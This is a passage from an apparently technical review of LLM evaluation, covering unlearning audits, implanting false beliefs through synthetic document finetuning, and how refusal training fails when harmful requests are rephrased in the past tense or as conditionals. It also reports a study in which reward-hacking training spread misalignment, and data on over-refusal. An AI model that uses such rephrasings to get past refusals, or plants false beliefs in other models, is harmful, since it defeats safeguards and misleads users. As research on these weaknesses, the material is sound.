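| NPO | 46 | 0.00 |
| All eight methods | 85 | 0.69 |

RMU pushes the model's activations on the target texts in a random direction. The median of 1.00 for rejection tuning fits ORT's result well. If training changes the reply but barely changes the stored information, a format that doesn't trigger the refusal should still get the answer. But the main score tracks the author's name, so it shows that the model still recognises whom the question is about, which doesn't establish that it remembers the particular fact.

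To find out whether the traces matter, Song and colleagues trained the models again on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). This recovery might partly reflect what TOFU authors have in common, since Feng and colleagues had found that training on some of them improves multiple-choice answers about others that the model has never seen. To reduce this problem, Song and colleagues gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its gains when measuring how many answers the other models recovered. The correlation between the score and this adjusted recovery was weaker, at 0.35, and only 0.18 among models that had passed the behavioural test, the group for which an internal audit would be most useful.

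The score also did not predict which individual facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a shared route for retrieving many facts, and that a little training on a few authors restores it. That would explain why the state of a whole model is easier to predict than whether a particular fact will return.

With a penalty for high audit scores added to the unlearning objective, the audit score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent. The training had apparently hidden the traces from the audit. Like a paraphrase test, the audit is much less informative once developers train on it.

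NPO's median of 0.00 may not mean that the knowledge was removed. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), decoders trained on hidden activations could still recover answers that NPO and a simplified version of it had suppressed. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the information seemed to be gone at the last layer but was still recoverable three layers earlier. A trained decoder can pick up weaker or less word-like traces than Song's audit, so the two results need not conflict. Different settings may also explain the difference, since scores varied widely among models that had undergone the same method. A low score could also come from general damage to the model, which would make it harder for any name to surface.

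*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), by contrast, found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments on models that answer questions about images. After unlearning, the models answered variants of the removed questions correctly about as often as models retrained without those questions. The original training had probably taught them little beyond the questions themselves, so a superficial method was enough to remove it. On two benchmarks, the original LLaVA model was 18 points more accurate than the retrained one on the training questions, but reordering the options reduced this advantage to 5 and 7 points. Results like this can't show how well unlearning would work on facts that a model has seen in thousands of different training texts, such as those about the famous people in ORT.

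### Facts that the model can work out again

Users can recover some knowledge even after an unlearning method has deleted it from a model. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a different paper with the same main title. Suppose the deleted fact is that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still contains the facts that Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, a user can infer the deleted fact from them.

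Wei and colleagues test for this by asking an unlearned model about related facts, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". They keep a fact if the model answers "yes" and the uncertainty of its answer,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

is at most 1 bit, where the *p_i* are adjusted probabilities of the three options. An even split between "yes" and one other answer gives exactly 1 bit. They then follow chains of such facts from the subject towards the removed object, and ask a stronger language model whether the removed fact follows from them. By this standard, the usual tests overestimate how much the methods remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a related result: for most of the models it tested, five unlearning methods left more knowledge recoverable through questions that needed several steps of reasoning than through direct ones.

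This is a stricter requirement than ORT's, and arguably a different one. A model retrained without any statement that Fuji is a volcano would still contain information about its crater, and could infer the same fact. Testing whether a fact can be inferred therefore doesn't show whether it was retained or deleted, unless the results are compared with those of a retrained model. The judge may also fill gaps in the chain from its own knowledge, a risk that Wei and colleagues tried to limit by calibrating its verdicts against those of human experts. Whether a fact was retained or inferred may not matter for privacy, because the person concerned is exposed either way. But to remove every inferable fact, a developer would have to delete true and harmless information, such as facts about craters.

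### When a model answers "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" may still have the knowledge stored. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. A model trained with a version of rejection tuning refused many open questions but stayed accurate when the questions came with options. Its refusals were therefore false, since it could still identify the correct answers.

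Training a model to refuse after another method had removed much of the knowledge made its refusals more accurate but fragile. A model that underwent RMU and then rejection tuning refused 63.4 percent of questions at first. When Gu and colleagues asked again with a mild follow-up, it refused only 26.2 percent both times, so about three in five of the original refusals disappeared.

Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, but a contrast item showed that they were responding to its position rather than its meaning. When the researchers kept the option in fifth place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", the models chose it about as often. When the positions were shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" in 19.2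 percent of cases and the irrelevant sentence in 17.7 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, takes the activation pattern that accompanies refusals in an unlearned model and trains the model to produce that pattern on the target texts. When ReVa was applied after RMU, the model refused 60.9 percent of open questions on the first attempt and 45.4 percent on both attempts. After BLUR, a newer method, the figures were 64.3 percent and 63.0 percent.

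Those refusals are stable when someone repeats the question, but they do not carry over to multiple choice. When "I don't know" was one of the options, the two ReVa models chose it only 7.2 and 9.2 percent of the time, less often than chance. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a model without the knowledge can reasonably guess on a multiple-choice question. But a model that had a general representation of its own ignorance, and used it in every format, should choose that option far more often. Changing activations instead of training on fixed replies made the refusals more durable, but they still depended on the question format.

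## Implanted beliefs tested beyond rewording

Reworded, translated and multiple-choice versions of a question all have the same fact as their answer. A person who believes a fact also acts on it, reasons from it and defends it, and testers can look for these signs in a model too. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) does this by testing *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like the facts a model learned in its original training. The tests cover tasks that involve the fact only indirectly, the model's answers under scrutiny and argument, and its activations.

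Researchers implanted false facts in language models by prompting, weight editing and synthetic document finetuning. Finetuning worked best by a wide margin, but it was much less effective for facts that contradict basic knowledge, and one internal measure could still distinguish most of the facts implanted this way from true ones.

### How documents implant a belief

Synthetic document finetuning starts from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model proposes types of documents (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each type, then writes the documents and revises them once. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each mixture.

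For a document with tokens d₁, …, dₙ, training raises

Σₜ log p_θ(dₜ | tag, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁),

where the tag is a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document, which the model never has to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained models tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to loosely related questions. The tag gives the model a cue for when such documents are likely, and testers then leave it out.

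Unlike ordinary question-and-answer training, this objective doesn't single out a particular question or answer. To predict the documents about cakes, the model has to predict "450°F" in many kinds of text, along with the consequences each text describes. Prompting adds the claim to the model's input without changing its weights. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most effective one.

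For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit and split each universe context into single-sentence edits, such as one that changes the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. These edits were difficult because AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, and many clauses had long subjects or made no sense without the clauses around them. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore apply to detailed stories, and it may do better on isolated facts.

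The documents don't have to be convincing to implant a belief. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the most implausible facts, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. The training seems to work by repeated prediction, with little weighing of evidence.

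### Twenty-four false facts

The facts fall into four classes, according to how much existing knowledge they have to overcome.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
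| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The cake fact is in the egregious class. A temperature of 450°F is not outlandish by itself, but the full story also has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and it contradicts a very large number of recipes.

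How well the implanting worked depended largely on how plausible the model already found the false claim. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This probability predicted how well the implanting would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. Scores for events after the model's training cutoff should be read with care, because the unmodified model already leaned towards the false versions. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the model found it more likely that those events hadn't happened.

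### The cake fact in each test

| Test | Task for the model | Sign that it believes in 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe | The code or recipe uses 450°F |
| Causal implication | Describe temperature-related safety rules for bakery kitchens | The rules assume hotter ovens |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | The estimate assumes the wear that hotter ovens suffer |
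| Scrutiny | Answer after a warning that recent training included something false | The answer is still 450°F |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F | The temperature stays uncorrected |
| Debate | Answer an opponent over four turns | The answer is still 450°F at the end |
| Longer reasoning | Think at length before answering | The answer is still 450°F |

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a chain of plausible guesses. The question in the bakery example never mentions baking temperature, so the model has to get from the budget to an oven's lifetime, and from there to the temperature bakers use. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and Slocum and colleagues dropped the answers it labeled ambiguous.

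Prompting and document training both did well on the three indirect tests, though less well on downstream tasks involving egregious facts. Weight editing largely failed. In a transcript that Slocum and colleagues published, the cake-trained model used 450°F in its Fermi estimate.

Other transcripts suggest that a model can pass some tests with less than the bakery example requires. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked the model given this fact to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. It cited the invented research as a reason for the programmes' growth, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350. None of these numbers depends on the implanted fact. A model would give much the same answer if the topic of trading psychology merely triggered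 a mention of Fibonacci ratios, the way a name acts as the trigger in the Porto example. A judge looking for signs of the fact could still count that answer as a success.

A related problem is that the test questions may overlap with the training text. The universe contexts include likely consequences of each fact, so some of the 40,000 documents may already have discussed, for example, safety in hotter bakeries. A correct answer would then not show whether the model had inferred it or remembered it.

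Still, the indirect tests detect something that direct questions miss. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents made little difference to results on direct questions but greatly improved results on the indirect tests. Two models can therefore be equally good at stating that bakers use 450°F but differ a lot in whether they apply it, and a tester who only rewords the question would miss that difference.

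Document training also passed the tests from earlier sections. The documents were all in English, but belief was just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken the belief, and two-option questions gave results similar to open ones. Weight edits made in English barely carried over to Hindi or Chinese, and Arora's newly taught facts also transferred poorly to Hindi. But those experiments used much smaller models than Llama 3.3 70B, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference.

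### Belief under challenge

In the scrutiny test, the model received a system prompt saying that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the false claim fell only slightly in the document-trained model but substantially in the prompted one. The document-trained model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

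This comparison puts the prompted model at a disadvantage because the false claim is in its prompt and it can infer that the warning refers to that claim, whereas the document-trained model gets no hint about which of its many beliefs is wrong. The test does establish that the prompted model still had the true answer available.

The critique test is fairer because it names the topic. Document-trained models usually missed the implanted error, except with the least plausible facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Another demanding format showed the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely. Neither prompting nor document training did well on this format for egregious facts.

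In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted fact for four turns. Document-trained models generally held their position and cited supporting details from the invented world, while prompted models often conceded. The published Kansas debate is a fairly easy test, since the opponent mainly argues that a vote that narrow could not have had such immediate effects. Citing the actual result would have been a stronger objection.

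Belief in the implanted facts dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the true world. But for most classes of fact, the unmodified model's belief in the true facts gave way about as readily when the search returned the false description. The drop therefore does not indicate that the implanted facts are shallow, since these models' ordinary knowledge also gives way to an authoritative source.

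Slocum and colleagues tested longer reasoning on Qwen3-32B, which can think in text before it answers. They implanted six facts and lengthened the reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. None of these consistently reduced belief. In the cake transcript, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F after almost 1,000 tokens. The model changed its position during reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training has never taught such models to question their own beliefs. If so, the result reflects how they reason more than how deeply the fact was implanted.

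A model might also pass all these tests by pretending to believe the fact. As a control, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend. It did well on ordinary questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its answers. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it also dropped the pretence far more often than document-trained models dropped their beliefs in subtle falsehoods and before-cutoff events. Role-play therefore explains the results poorly for these two classes.

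### Two kinds of truth probe

A *standard truth probe* learns to separate truth from falsehood on ordinary facts, and the researchers then apply it to implanted ones. Slocum and colleagues took the activation *a* at the last token of a statement, in layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model, and fitted

P(true | a) = σ(w·a + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *w* is the direction that best separates the two groups. The training set was 200 true and false statements that sort people, companies, plants and so on into categories.

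For the cake fact, the test would pair a question offering both temperatures with each answer in turn. The implanted belief counts as present only if the probe classifies the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false. Most facts implanted by documents met this condition, except the most egregious, but so did most facts implanted by prompting.

The success of prompting casts doubt on this probe as a test of belief. The probe classifies the prompted model's false claims as true, even though the model returns to the truth as soon as someone challenges it. The probe may track what is true according to the text at hand, or which answer the model is about to defend. Slocum and colleagues got more useful results by adding the scrutiny prompt before applying the probe. This lowered the rate at which the probe classified false claims as true, more for prompting than for document training.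 The probe is also sensitive to surface form, since on statements written as ordinary chat replies it gave high rates of "belief" in the false facts even for the unmodified model.

An *adversarial truth probe* is also trained on implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same document method, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts, labelled by whether they are actually true, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The implanted true facts serve as a control, because a probe that only detected synthetic training would classify them as false, like the implanted false facts.

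This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all the after-cutoff events and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Any probe would be expected to miss the after-cutoff events, because the model had read about them only in the synthetic documents and had no basis for telling a false event from a true one implanted in the same way. The three before-cutoff misses are better evidence that an implanted fact can displace an old one, because the original training data contradicted those events.

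The standard probe tests whether an implanted fact falls on the true side of a line drawn for ordinary facts, which is closer to what people mean by belief. The adversarial probe tests whether *any* direction separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Finding such a direction does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The model may not use the direction, and a person can often tell facts learned at school from facts read last week while believing both.

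Slocum and colleagues make the same objection to their own result. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the adversarial direction down into features. Some respond to false claims and conspiracy theories, which looks like disbelief, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web text does, so the probe may partly detect that the documents presented the fact as unexpected. Implanted true facts control for this only if their documents expressed as much surprise, and the documents about false facts probably expressed more.

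*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of finetuning in models trained on five of these facts, including the cake fact, and Slocum and colleagues found such traces even while their models processed unrelated web text. A probe could use these traces without detecting any doubt. Shifting the activations along the adversarial direction while the cake model answers could test this. If the answer moved from 450°F to 350°F, the direction would be related to belief, but if it stayed the same, the probe had probably found a trace.

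Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a measure that needs no training on implanted facts. Their "Jacobian lens" translates middle-layer activations into words, much as Song's audit of unlearned models did, and they counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In a document-trained model, few such words appeared for the implanted fact, but many appeared for false facts it had not been trained on. This is evidence against hidden disbelief in the implanted fact, and against the training having made the model accept everything.

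In another method, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts. They put each document's fact before it in a special field of the prompt, so that the model would believe whatever appeared there. For facts it had never seen, the share of simple questions that the model answered as if it believed the fact, without citing the prompt, rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The lens showed few signs of falsity, but this model gave way under push-back more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact, so a lack of internal doubt is apparently not enough to make a belief firm.

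### How the three methods compare

| | Prompting | Weight editing (AlphaEdit) | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect use | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Mostly passes |
| Scrutiny and debate | Mostly fails | Fails | Passes, except on many egregious facts |
| Standard probe | Mostly classifies the fact as true | Does so much less often | Mostly classifies the fact as true |
| Adversarial probe | Mostly detects the falsehood | Mostly detects the falsehood | Misses only the most plausible facts |

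The pattern shows that these tests don't measure a single quantity, since a method can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Prompting produces good Fermi estimates, which require several steps of reasoning, but fails when somebody asks the model whether it is sure. A prompt makes a claim available, which is enough for the model to use it, but the model can defend the claim only if the old answer no longer competes with it. AlphaEdit's failure on indirect use fits the earlier evidence that such edits tie a name to an output, including the finding that edited models often fail to respond to "not".

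The rows are not all from the same models. The behavioural tests used 70-billion-parameter models with one implanted fact each, and the adversarial probe used an 8-billion-parameter model with 40 implanted facts. These results therefore don't show whether the adversarial probe would have found signs of falsehood in a cake model that defended 450°F in debate.

### Articles versus questions and answers

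The success of document training is surprising given earlier work on how the format of training text affects what a model learns. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, but the models then answered only 11 percent of exam-style questions about those events correctly.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models on facts about real and invented entities, varying the format of the training text and of the test separately. They used about 10,000 characters for each fact, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the information, so a failure could not simply mean the question was too hard.

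Accuracy was generally highest when the test resembled the training text. But models trained on questions and answers filled in blanks in Wikipedia-style articles more accurately than models trained on such articles. Training on articles gave no comparable advantage on questions. Zhao and colleagues found no simple explanation, since both formats contained roughly the same amount of information.

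Multi-step reasoning was the exception. Models trained on questions and answers could state a new fact and still fail to use it as a step in an argument. Training on worked reasoning helped but made direct recall worse, and reasoning accuracy stayed fairly low in every format. Numbers were also harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number, which would matter for a fact like 450°F.

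The amount of text probably explains much of the conflict with Slocum's results. Ten thousand characters are roughly 2,500 tokens, whereas Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per fact, about 8,000 times as much. In their experiments, belief typically appeared only after 1 to 5 million tokens. Invented conversations worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides, but less well when it learned only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. The choice between articles and conversations seems to matter little with that much varied text, but it matters a great deal with a few pages per fact. A poor result on questions after so little training text may reflect the format of that text more than any limit on what the model could represent.

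*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares how two kinds of training affect a model's behaviour. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views had weaker effects further from politics, but still changed results on a task that measures gender bias. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than facts from documents do. However, the two kinds of training also differed in subject, and a sentiment about factory farming has less obvious consequences for a task than an oven temperature does for a recipe.

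### Effects on later training

A belief should also influence what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated settings, such as by deceiving users. Earlier work found that describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevents this spread. If a model already believed that hacking was acceptable, that belief should have the same effect.

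Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum's, expressing the new view when asked, applying it in related tasks and holding to it in debate. Next they trained it by trial and error on coding problems whose tests could be exploited, until it did so almost every time. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of the same training without the documents. The documents appear to have made the spread of misalignment worse, while the prompt still prevented it.

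A second set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model did not have. After the same training on coding problems, the model given these documents gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as a link between hacking and bad behaviour in general.

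Their experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, and it tested a norm, "hacking is acceptable", whereas Slocum and colleagues studied facts. The documents also mention hacking and alignment together thousands of times, which may have strengthened the link they were meant to break. Even so, passing the behavioural tests evidently didn't predict how the belief would affect later training. For the cake fact, a comparable test would be to train the model on new material about ovens or pastry and check whether it generalises as if bakers used 450°F.

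Training on documents can also have unintended effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether entities were real, using real ones, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones. Models trained on documents about a single false fact had lost much of their ability to tell real from unreal, though the one model trained on thousands of facts had mostly kept it. A model could therefore seem to believe an implanted fact deeply partly because it has become more willing to accept things as real in general. Questions about unrelated falsehoods can check for this, as contrast items do in a test of rewording.

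### Belief-like tendencies

The model that applies the inverse cube law and then marks it as an error is easier to describe as having many belief-like tendencies than as either believing the law or not. These tendencies usually agree for facts from the original training but can conflict for implanted ones. On this view, the question "Does the model believe that bakers use 450°F?" is incomplete unless it specifies the situation. A developer who wants a model to write consistent recipes needs different tendencies from one who wants it to keep a false belief when someone argues against it.

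*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a belief does not give researchers a model whose beliefs they know, because they have to check the result with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. The model could still be role-playing, or its apparent belief could depend on context. How much a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it.

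*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that belief is still a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in the settings it studied, as long as the belief is not equated with the answer to a single prompt. The paper treats each prompt as an imperfect measurement of an underlying belief and assesses how good that measurement is. By that standard, the question "At what temperature do bakers bake cakes?" measures belief fairly poorly, since models trained on paraphrases and models trained on varied documents answer it almost equally well.

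## Refusal training, verb tense and trigger words

Model editing and document training put particular facts into a model. Refusal training has to teach a general rule, that the model should decline requests whose answers would do harm. Developers teach this rule by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. A model could fit these examples by learning to recognise harm, or by learning the grammar, words and topics that the harmful examples happen to share.

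### Harmful requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had a language model rewrite each one as a question about the past. Models that refused the direct requests often answered questions about the same topics in the past tense. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers for 1 percent of the direct requests and for 88 percent of the topics when asked in the past tense.

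The 88 percent is the share of requests for which at least one of 20 past-tense versions drew a harmful answer. With a single attempt the rate was 57 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1 percent. If every topic had carried the same 57 percent risk on each attempt, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so GPT-4o must have refused some topics very reliably in the past tense and others hardly at all. The past tense worked less well on requests about harassment, disinformation and adult content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that such requests contain conspicuous words that are enough to trigger a refusal.

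As a control, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future. GPT-4o failed to refuse on 61 percent of topics, again counting a topic if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on only 5 percent, compared with 53 percent in the past tense. The past tense evidently matters, but on GPT-4o much of the effect appeared without it. To explain the difference between the tenses, they suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

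The gap between tenses was still there in late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put 60 requests about crimes and abuses familiar in West Africa to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, in English and Hausa, and tried each prompt once. The models answered safely 40.0 percent of the time in the present tense, 15.6 percent in the past and 57.2 percent in the future. Some requests concerned fairly minor wrongdoing, such as cheating in exams, which may be why even the present-tense figure is so low. Newer models have since replaced all three.

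### What retraining changed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether more training would close the gap. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense requests covering 50 of the topics. Every past-tense request was paired with the same one-line refusal. They tested the trained model on the other 50 topics and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on subjects similar to those of the harmful ones.

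| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Topics with a harmful answer in the past tense, best of 20 (percent) | Harmless borderline requests refused (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74 | 3 |
| 2 percent | 24 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 0 | 22 |
| 10 percent | 2 | 32 |
| 30 percent | 0 | 61 |

The gap nearly disappeared on topics the retraining had never covered when the mix was 5 percent or higher, so the model had not just memorised a list of topics. But it also refused far more harmless requests, 22 percent with the 5 percent mix and 61 percent with the largest mix.

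All four mixes contained the same 394 refusals, so the "dose" varied only through the number of ordinary conversations, which fell from about 7,500 in the 5 percent mix to about 900 in the 30 percent mix. The rise in over-refusal from 22 to 61 percent therefore came from fewer examples of answering. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off, and they already consider the 2 percent mix an advance. Meta's Llama-3 8B had a similar past-tense failure rate, 27 percent, but refused 19 percent of the borderline requests.

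Did the retraining repair the model's concept of a harmful request, or did it add a second pattern for past-tense questions? A third possibility is that the model simply became readier to refuse. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Test | Recognises harm in any form | Has a rule for past-tense questions about wrongdoing | Is readier to refuse in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question about the past, new topic | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
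| Harmless command on a nearby topic | Answers | Answers | Often refuses |
| Harmless question about past wrongdoing | Answers | Refuses | Often refuses |
| Harmful request in a form the training left out | Refuses | Often answers | Often refuses |

The experiment covered the first two rows. After training on the 5 percent mix, the model refused seven times as many borderline requests. Those requests were commands, so a general shift towards refusing would explain the increase, but a repaired concept or a narrow rule about the past would not. With the 2 percent mix, over-refusal barely changed while past-tense failures fell by two thirds, which fits either a repaired concept or a narrow rule. Harmless questions about the past would distinguish the two. A model with a repaired concept should still explain how investigators caught the bank robbers of the 1930s, while a model with a rule about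 past wrongdoing would decline.

In *Mood Matters* (2026), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues provide evidence on the last row. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier refusal training, on three versions of a general instruction dataset. In two versions, about 1 percent of the examples were harmful requests with refusals. These requests were all commands in one version and a mixture of grammatical forms in the other. The third version had no such examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

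| Form of the test request | No refusal examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Question in the present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question in the past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question in the future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Conditional sentence | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Refusal training on commands stopped all harmful answers to commands, some to questions and almost none to conditional sentences. Refusal therefore spread to forms outside the training examples, but very unevenly.

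The paper describes the mixed training as lowering the worst-case rate from 85 to 8 percent, but those figures are for conditional sentences. After the mixed training, the model did worst on plain commands, failing on 23 percent of them, whereas the commands-only model had not failed on any. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the mixed data contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the dataset, mostly commands with helpful answers, still trained the model to follow them. A model that had learned from the varied examples to recognise harm should not do worst on the most ordinary form of request. This model seems to have learned several partly separate patterns, each as strong as its share of the examples, though a run with more refusal examples might do better. The results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so a general shift towards refusing could account for some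 of the improvement on the other forms.

### Whether a question about the past is the same request

This assumes that the present-tense and past-tense versions of a request mean the same thing, but they may not. Someone who asks how people once committed a crime may be studying history, and a good answer would describe what happened without giving instructions. Some change in behaviour between the tenses would then be correct, as it is for a contrast item.

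The objection is right about refusals but weaker about harmful content. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it changed its safety training for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to comply or refuse according to the user's intent makes it brittle when the intent is unclear, and they train on the safety of the output instead. By that standard, a model may answer a historical question and decline the corresponding command, as long as neither reply contains usable instructions.

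Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored answers too, so the objection applies only partly to their result, and how far it applies depends on the judge. The 88 percent figure for GPT-4o came from using GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-3 70B, which was instructed to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details, produced a figure of 65 percent. About a quarter of the original failures may therefore have been general accounts of the past, or cases where the judges differed for other reasons. Results from OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, are consistent with this. Summaries of their reasoning often included an acknowledgment that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the models then treated it as a historical matter, and their answers tended to be less specific.

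The grammar experiments also limit how much a change of meaning can explain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had both turned commands into questions and moved them into the past. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes. In their commands-only model, turning a command into a present-tense question raised the failure rate from 0 to 38 percent, and moving the question into the past raised it to 58 percent. About two thirds of the gap in that model therefore had nothing to do with history. They also tested 16 finished models, and every one failed more often on some other grammatical form than on commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The worst form was always the conditional, which makes a request hypothetical but doesn't place it in the past.

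Andriushchenko and Flammarion had guessed that refusals carry over between languages but not between tenses because models represent each tense differently. Klerings and colleagues found little sign that the representation of harm depends on grammar. They trained a probe to separate harmful commands from harmless borderline ones and applied it unchanged to the other seven forms. It was right about 70 percent of the time in every form, including commands, which is modest given that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Still, it worked equally well across forms in which the models' behaviour differed greatly, which suggests that the forms share a representation of harm.

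If the model has the information about harm, something else must determine whether it acts on it. Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for this in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and found a feature that responds to commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful non-command that it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount did this only 18 percent of the time. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 percent of the harmless borderline requests it had answered, depending on their grammatical form. Suppressing the feature had much less effect, and led to harmful answers for only 8 percent of harmful commands. In a separate check, three larger models refused almost no everyday commands. Refusal in these models seems to depend on both signs of harm and the form of a command, so a harmful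 request in another form can fail to trigger a refusal even though the model represents the harm.

The most likely cause is the training data. In the datasets used to train three families of open models, 59 to 87 percent of the prompts were commands, depending on the training stage. But in two of the three, the refusal examples were more balanced between commands and questions than the rest of the data, and those models still had the problem. A shortage of refusals for questions therefore doesn't fully explain it.

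### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also mentions cabinets, documents and offices, and training links everything in the request to the refusal. They use the term *refusal trigger* for what remains of a harmful request after its harmful intent is removed.

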